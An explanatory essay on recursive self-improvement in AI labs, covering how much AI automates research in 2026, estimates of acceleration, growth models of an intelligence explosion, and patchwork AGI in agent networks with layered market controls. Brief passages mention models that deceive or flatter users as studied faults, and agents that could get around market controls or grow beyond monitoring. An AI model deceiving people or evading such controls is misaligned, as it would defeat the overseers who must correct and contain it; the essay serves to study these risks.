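A frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable AI models, is also a composed system. It combines models, ordinary software, data centres and people, and its main product is the next model. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold usually has to keep the model it started with, but a laboratory regularly replaces its model. If AI did all of a laboratory's work, that would be RSI in the strongest sense. In 2026 AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories and runs many of the experiments, but people still make nearly all the decisions about what to work on.

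### Who does each step

The research group Epoch AI has drawn up a list of more than sixty tasks that go into building a frontier model, sorted into six phases. It rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and it admits that the ratings are subjective. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same phases to classify what coding agents do inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is a similar account from the company that makes the Claude models. Together they give a rough picture of who does what:

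| Phase | Examples | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Which problems to work on, where the computing power goes | People. High-level planning is a minimal part of what agents produce |
| Design | Research ideas, engineering plans | Mostly people, though agents have designed all the experiments in some projects |
| Build | Code, datasets | AI writes most of the code, and people direct and review it |
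| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware | Agents increasingly watch runs and trace faults. People decide whether to scale up or pause |
| Analyse | Results of experiments | Agents do a growing share, and people judge which results to pursue |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, technical help | People, though agents now give much of the technical help |

Some of these changes were unplanned. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Staff report that coding agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements.

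### Code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its production software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks this figure is conservative, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that ordinary software generated. Anthropic's leaders had put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The company's October securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90 per cent for September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The share had probably risen since May, but some of the difference may come from what each figure counts.

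The amount of code grew even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research sped up that much.

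Anthropic says that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to produce, people ask for more of it, including code they would once have considered a waste of time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, but no company would have assigned someone to it for that long.

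More code also needs more checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

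Claude is superhuman at this task, but Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speed-up of real training. The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. In real use, AlphaEvolve's improved kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent.

Agents have also designed experiments for themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which they worked on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured success as

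share of gap recovered = (s − f) / (c − f),

where f is the weak supervisor's own score, c is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers, and s is its score when it trains under the weak supervisor. If f were 60 and c were 80, recovering 23 per cent of the gap would mean a score of 64.6, and recovering 97 per cent would mean 79.4. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing.

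The difference is very large, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents a reliable evaluator from the start.

### The estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's own work of this kind in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. It made the estimate by having its own models rate who had led the work. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

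This is the broadest figure that any laboratory has given. One obvious weakness is that the raters are closely related to the system they rate. A researcher may supply the crucial idea in one sentence and leave Claude to produce the next ten pages. If a rater gave Claude the credit, the estimate would be too high, and rating more work would not correct the error.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the total. Suppose people at a laboratory continue their 100 existing projects, while Claude leads 35 minor projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Claude's share is then 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent, although none of the original projects has gone any faster. Anthropic reports that staff do use Claude for such extra work, including exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup.

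A constant bias in the ratings could hardly produce a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, so the trend is probably real even if the level is wrong. How far the trend can be extrapolated is much less clear. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads, but the judgement tests described below suggest that it is harder.

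### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it now says it has met that goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Under the definition, people choose the tasks, and the agents still need roughly as much help with them as one would expect an intern to need. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

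OpenAI also reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than humans worked. But running time measures effort rather than results, and an agent can spend hours on an idea that an experienced researcher would have quickly rejected. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, which alone would allow more experiments.

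### Are the models improving faster?

A laboratory could produce 45 times as much code without improving its models any faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

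METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this scale 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

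METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR on the most important step, attributing the acceleration to AI.

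Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In the public version of a report in August, it said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, which is a threshold in its safety policy. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

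### Why a tenfold speed-up of researchers might only double progress

Anthropic's staff believe that AI speeds up their own work by much more than a factor of two. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports informal estimates of about 12 times by the autumn. People tend to overestimate such gains, as Anthropic acknowledges, but the answers don't contradict METR's figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why:

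1. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Researchers mainly improve the efficiency. Suppose that each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units with compute growing as before, efficiency has to contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
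3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months it takes even more labour to keep up the new pace.

With somewhat different assumptions in the first two steps, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. After adding the third step, Cotra settles on 10 times, though this estimate is very uncertain.

Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers must become to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it then saw, or a roughly 40-fold gain if the one it saw was the fourfold gain in the poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at only about fivefold. METR's result makes the 40-fold estimate hard to believe. If progress has doubled mainly because of AI, that estimate would mean researchers are working 40 times as fast, and even their own optimistic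 estimates are far lower.

These estimates have already changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The main reason is an estimate that AI is speeding up one laboratory's research. Whether a doubled rate of research leads to further doublings depends on how fast research gets harder.

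### Google's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

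At the end of November, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models. Both statements can be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without making it faster than before. If each advance takes twice as much work as it did a year ago and AI does the extra work, the index will keep rising at its old rate, whereas without AI it would have slowed down. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term broadly, and he was speaking after Google had released further models.

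The October report is better evidence about speed than the later remark, because only the report contains a measurement. It also fits METR's finding that acceleration looks weaker across all developers than at Anthropic alone. This difference may lie in the laboratories themselves or in the indexes used to measure them. A company that publishes its own index can also choose what goes into it.

### Judging what is worth doing

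The weakest component is research judgement, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested a small part of it using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

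The test favours the models because the researchers had chosen badly in every case. Anthropic also tried 127 moments in which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models did better than the researcher only about 20 per cent of the time. A laboratory that let the model overrule its researchers would therefore correct some mistakes but also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

Choosing between whole projects seems to be harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. The model did only a little better than guessing, which would average 50 per cent and typically vary by about five points either way on 92 pairs.

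In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. These results show no sign of the rapid improvement models have made at coding, though the test has too few pairs to show that models have become worse at judging research.

The test treats the experts' opinion as the right answer, so a model that disagreed with the experts and turned out to be right would lose points. The only real remedy would be to carry out both projects in each pair and see which one worked, which would be slow and very expensive.

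*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on problems where public benchmarks already defined success. The agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making the models less capable. They proposed training methods and data, and their best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

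These methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. When Chen and colleagues had the agents start from human ideas, the results did not improve. The agents may have needed less judgement than the experts, rather than having better judgement, because an agent with a benchmark can try a method, look at the score and drop the method if it fails. In *TASTE*, by contrast, a model has to choose before anyone has run an experiment.

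How much Claude's lack of good judgement slows a laboratory depends on how AI progress usually happens. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude does this work well. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, each person could direct far more work than before.

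That is a reasonable argument for a large speed-up, but a weaker one for the claim that judgement hardly matters. Anthropic also says it now has far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. When anyone can get an experiment built in an afternoon, somebody still has to decide which of a thousand experiments will get the computing power. The pace of research depends more on that decision as the other steps take less effort.

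### Where people are still needed

AI already does parts of the loop without people, such as speeding up a training program or, in the alignment experiment, improving training methods. In both cases people supplied the goal and the evaluator beforehand.

AI does not yet produce the next model without people, who choose the research directions, decide which results to trust and approve the large training runs. People also review much of the code. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI's lack of ability only partly explains this dependence on people. A company could already let an agent approve a large training run, but a bad decision might waste months of computing power or produce a model that nobody can control.

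The case is only partly relevant to the question about narrow components. Claude writes code, reviews it, traces faults and designs experiments, so one general model fills many of the roles that Drexler once expected to go to separate services. The laboratories are also trying to automate AI research, so the resulting improvement is deliberate. Narrow systems could probably take over the steps that have a clear test of success, such as speeding up a kernel. They look least suited to choosing a research direction, which has no such test and may also require knowing about all the other steps.

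## Whether a partly automated research loop accelerates: a worked model

AI now does some steps of AI research many times faster than people can, and barely helps with others. The slow steps largely set the pace of the whole. Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as ever. The whole process then runs

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. Take a project of 100 days in which AI speeds up 90 days' worth of work tenfold, so that s = 0.9 and k = 10. Those 90 days shrink to nine, the other ten remain, and the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

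The formula assumes that research tasks come in fixed proportions, so every project needs its ten days of human work however little the rest costs. Researchers usually have some choice. Someone who can get a hundred tests run overnight may not need to think so hard about which ones to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a ceiling that allows for this:

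(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. At σ = 0 the tasks come in fixed proportions, and with s = 0.9 the ceiling is again 10. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 370. Getting near 370 would take practically unlimited AI labour, but the limit of 10 clearly depends on assuming fixed proportions.

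Both figures describe a single jump in speed. After the jump, research might keep accelerating or slow down again because each discovery makes the next one harder.

### When improvement speeds itself up

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones devised for whole economies. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many copies of an equally good system on the same chips. Let E be research effort. Then

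growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

1. If a fixed number of people do the research, E stays the same while A rises. The last factor shrinks, so growth slows.
2. Now suppose AI does all of the research. Each doubling of A lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A.
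3. Putting A in place of E makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), which is A^(λ − β).
4. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If it is smaller, every improvement lowers it.

Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β. Growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. If we call each doubling of A a generation, each generation takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In this example, β is 1 and the first generation takes 12 months.

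| r | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12 months | 9.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 15.8 months | 20.9 months |

In every row, AI does all the research and each generation helps to build the next. In the bottom row, progress still slows with each generation. Good's intelligence explosion would therefore follow only if r is above 1.

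The growth in the top row can't continue forever either. Its generations get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 50 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and note that in finite systems some friction normally turns such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. One friction is the training run, which can take three months or more, while the entire sixth generation in the top row would take only three months. Laboratories could get around this for a while by improving existing models after their main training.

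The equation applies equally well to a laboratory full of separate programs, provided that together they do the research.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume fully automated research and ask whether r would exceed 1. Forethought's researchers have put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

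*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates of r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, and compared it with estimates of how much more efficient the algorithms had become. If doubling the effort had quadrupled the efficiency, r would be 2. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide, and only the one for language models, from about 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

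*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) averages the three central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. With those values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at the present rate then takes about five weeks.

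This timetable also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, which is odd if they sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold rise takes longer, about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the bigger doubt is whether r is above 1.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure effort. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that contributed much to residual connections, a technique language models rely on. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power after late 2022. Each year, computing spend grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, these figures give an r of about 0.96. Measuring the same kind of progress differently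 is enough to move r across the threshold.

The estimates of r could be too low or too high. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise r, because academic resources have probably grown more slowly than those of companies. Chan and colleagues warn that r may be overestimated. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements pay off only at large scale, so the estimates may credit software with gains that came from more chips.

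Treating better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI is also a problem. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. If smarter researchers matter much more than additional ones, r could be higher than estimated. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

### Can AI labour replace experiments?

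The main objection is that research needs experiments, which take computing power that no amount of AI labour can replace. Labour would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, while a model needs around 500,000 for a day's research work. If expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than present models, that would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But most of them might spend their time waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

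How badly they would be held up depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power, which economists again measure with an elasticity σ. (This σ describes two inputs to research, whereas the σ in the first part described different research tasks.) If the two inputs start out equally important, computing power stays fixed and σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

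| σ | Largest possible gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Davidson discusses the third case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), where unlimited superintelligent labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. This would be a hard limit, but at that speed a year's progress would take 12 days. The objection can therefore be correct and still allow an enormous acceleration, though below about 0.5 it allows very little.

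*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ, and it produced two opposite results. It examines OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies switch heavily from one input to the other when relative prices change, the two must be good substitutes. Measured this way, σ was 2.58, which would remove the limit.

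They then assumed that researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the newest ones, rather than computing power as such. As the newest models grow, each such experiment takes more computing power. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiment and the final training run in the same proportion. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are used in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone would bring no gain.

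Both numbers are too weakly supported to rely on. They come from 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one source for how much computing power went to research, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on computing for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year. This matters most for the second estimate, where using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

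Ho and Whitfill examined an intermediate case, σ = 1. It has no absolute limit, but growth in labour alone counts only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. Computing power accounts for about two thirds of that spending, so they cut r to a third of its value. This lowers their central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the loop slows down. Cotra's square-root rule for the laboratories is the same calculation with a computing share of one half.

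The best of several replies from people who expect an explosion is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carried over to the full one, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether there is an explosion. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will behave from experiments on small ones. It might, since good researchers are skilled at designing informative experiments.

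Another reply is that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. This is good evidence against a very low σ for raw computing power. The evidence is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, because the computing power each one needs has risen along with the supply of chips.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) supports the sceptics with evidence that the algorithmic improvements that help most in large models also tend to take the most computing power to find and confirm. A laboratory with fixed computing power might therefore find many small improvements but miss the ones it most needs.

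Ho and Whitfill want to settle the matter by experiment, for instance by giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. This would be much better evidence than another analysis of old spending data. But very few organisations have the budget to test ideas at the largest scale.

### When people still do part of the work

AI doesn't do all the research, but most estimates of r assume that it does. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 therefore start from partial automation.

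In the simple formula, the limit on the speed-up is 10 when AI does 90 per cent of the work, 100 when it does 99 per cent and 1,000 when it does 99.9 per cent. A loop could therefore keep accelerating without ever becoming fully automatic, as long as the human share shrank fast enough. Tadepalli works out how fast that is. AI has to improve in two ways at once:

- **Capability**, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold everything up.
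- **Efficiency**, the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and the lower of the two sets the long-run pace. Tadepalli estimated r for capability at 3.45, using METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. His estimate for efficiency was only 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress explodes in 49 per cent of his simulations.

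The 49 per cent figure mostly reflects ignorance, and Tadepalli puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is probably the bottleneck. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the true chance of an explosion may well be lower.

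Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead how much each gain in an AI model's capability has to help research. Their condition multiplies the strengths of the links in the loop:

1. Software efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, roughly threefold a year each, so the return on effort is about 1.
2. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale that METR used at Anthropic.
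3. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. The company's models rose by about 16 points over the same period, so the gain works out at 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and people's work is only part of research effort, so the loop was well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

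METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with this. When AI takes over part of the work, research can jump to a higher speed even if r is below 1. It then slows down unless people keep adding staff and chips, or AI takes over more of the work.

### Lambert's "lossy" improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the loop will ever run so smoothly. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but rejects the idea that the loop can close, amplify itself and keep running without losing efficiency. He describes three kinds of friction.

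The research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a test, but users may not find the model more useful. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without spoiling what the model already does well. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which a single score doesn't measure.

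Each additional agent also adds less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working in parallel, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Having an AI system direct the agents doesn't remove this limit, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

Finally, people argue about resources. Most of the early gains came from local improvements that cost less than a million dollars a day. Lambert doubts that any company will let AI use billions of dollars' worth of computing power entirely by itself.

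Most of this fits into the growth model. Agents that repeat each other's work lower λ, and the growing complexity of AI systems raises β. The narrowness of automated research keeps s below 1. Lambert doesn't estimate any of these quantities, so the essay gives good reasons to expect a lower r but doesn't show that r is below 1. His point about similar models seems the strongest, because the simple equation treats a million copies of one model as a million researchers with their own ideas.

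Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Whether it does depends partly on the scale. The Epoch index rises by equal steps when efficiency multiplies by equal factors, so exponential growth in efficiency would look like a straight line on the index. METR's doubling is a change in the slope of that line, which counts somewhat against Lambert's forecast, although a single change could still turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve.

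### What one more component can change

In a loop made of narrow components, the missing or slowest part limits the overall speed. The value of a new component therefore depends heavily on what the others can already do. Suppose that choosing experiments is 10 per cent of research work, and someone builds a component that does it well and 100 times as fast as people. Research speeds up by only 11 per cent in a laboratory with no other automation. If the laboratory has already made the other 90 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, adding the same component raises the total speed-up from about 9 times to 100 times.

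Those figures leave out computing power, which would probably become the bottleneck long before then. But they show why testing a component by itself is a bad way to judge how it will affect a loop. The first laboratory might reasonably regard the component as a minor convenience. Judging which research is worth doing, the step that AI now does worst, could be a component of this kind.

Adding a part can also cause a burst of progress that soon ends, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose that training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total cost by a quarter, and even making it free cuts the total only by half. AlphaEvolve's kernel left even less room for savings, since it took up only about 5 per cent of Gemini's training time. During a spurt, progress might look very much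 like the start of an explosion.

However, the loop can accelerate with only the abilities that speed up AI research, rather than the full range of human abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think the first self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to be narrow, in fields such as software and mathematics where results can be checked quickly and reliably, while messier fields lag behind. A composed system might then become extraordinarily good at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at running a company. Its abilities might not stay narrow, because it could find an algorithm for learning new subjects from very few examples.

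## Networks of limited agents: when safe parts make an unsafe whole

A composed system could become general without anyone planning it. Google chose every part of AlphaEvolve, but agents from different companies can now find each other online and exchange work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call the possible result patchwork AGI. It is a network of agents that together can do the full range of human intellectual work, although each agent alone falls well short of that. The researchers think general ability may first appear in this form. They cite Drexler's services model as a precedent, but they worry most about networks that nobody designed, because a developer who built one on purpose could at least add safeguards.

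### How a network could become general

Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could write alone:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job and asks agent B for source material.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D can run code, and uses it to look for trends in the figures.
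5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

By late 2026 a single general model with a search tool could write such a report, so the example shows how a network pools skills but not why anyone would need one. A better reason to use a network is to save money. If reading a filing costs $2 with a top model and 5 cents with a specialised one, a company with 10,000 filings a month saves $19,500 a month by using the specialised model.

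Shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which links agents to each other, make agents easier to connect. Without a standard, 100 agents would need 4,950 custom connections for every pair to work together, whereas with one, each agent only needs to support the standard. Tomašev and colleagues think such protocols may matter as much as the agents' own skills. The network stays sparse while connecting agents takes a lot of work. If it comes to take almost no work, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safety measures for it.

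General ability could also appear suddenly, for example if somebody introduced an orchestrator that was much better at choosing the right agent for each task. The network could then do far more even though no other agent had changed. It may not need a central orchestrator, since agents could find each other in directories or buy each other's skills. The network could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues still count the network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

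A test of any single agent would miss all this, so they suggest watching the network for other signs:

- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, in many different fields.
- The hardest task that any group can complete gets harder quickly.
- New combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents form a stable, busy cluster that handles more and more of the work.

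The signs are sensible, but they are useful only if someone can observe them. Each company can monitor its own agents, but there may be no company that can see the whole of a cluster spanning six companies.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in controlled markets with four layers of protection:

- **Market design.** Every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, and permissions only for its registered role. It may have to pay a deposit that it loses if it behaves harmfully. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity jumps.
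- **Baseline agent safety.** Before entry, each agent has to show that it resists manipulation and that people can reliably stop it.
- **Monitoring and oversight.** Software looks for the signs of emerging general ability, and independent people can investigate and intervene.
- **Regulation.** Laws assign liability for collective harm, insurers charge more for risky agents, and governments limit how much computing power one group can accumulate.

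Tomašev and colleagues argue that controlling a market of agents could be easier than controlling a single AGI, because transactions between agents are visible while a model's reasoning is hard to inspect. That is a real advantage, but the plan works only if agents stay inside the market. The market must affect the outside world to be useful, and every channel to the outside is also a possible way around the controls. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer agents that skip them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that agents with safety certificates will command a higher price, and they acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

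Certifying each agent is the most familiar of these measures, but it isn't enough, because safe agents can form an unsafe network. Engineers learned decades ago that even ordinary machines can be unsafe when each part is safe.

### A spacecraft whose parts worked

When the United States developed its Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), nobody yet had the specific job of making the whole system safe, and problems arose where the components met.

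The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety and reliability are different properties. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. An accident can therefore happen even when every component has met its specification.

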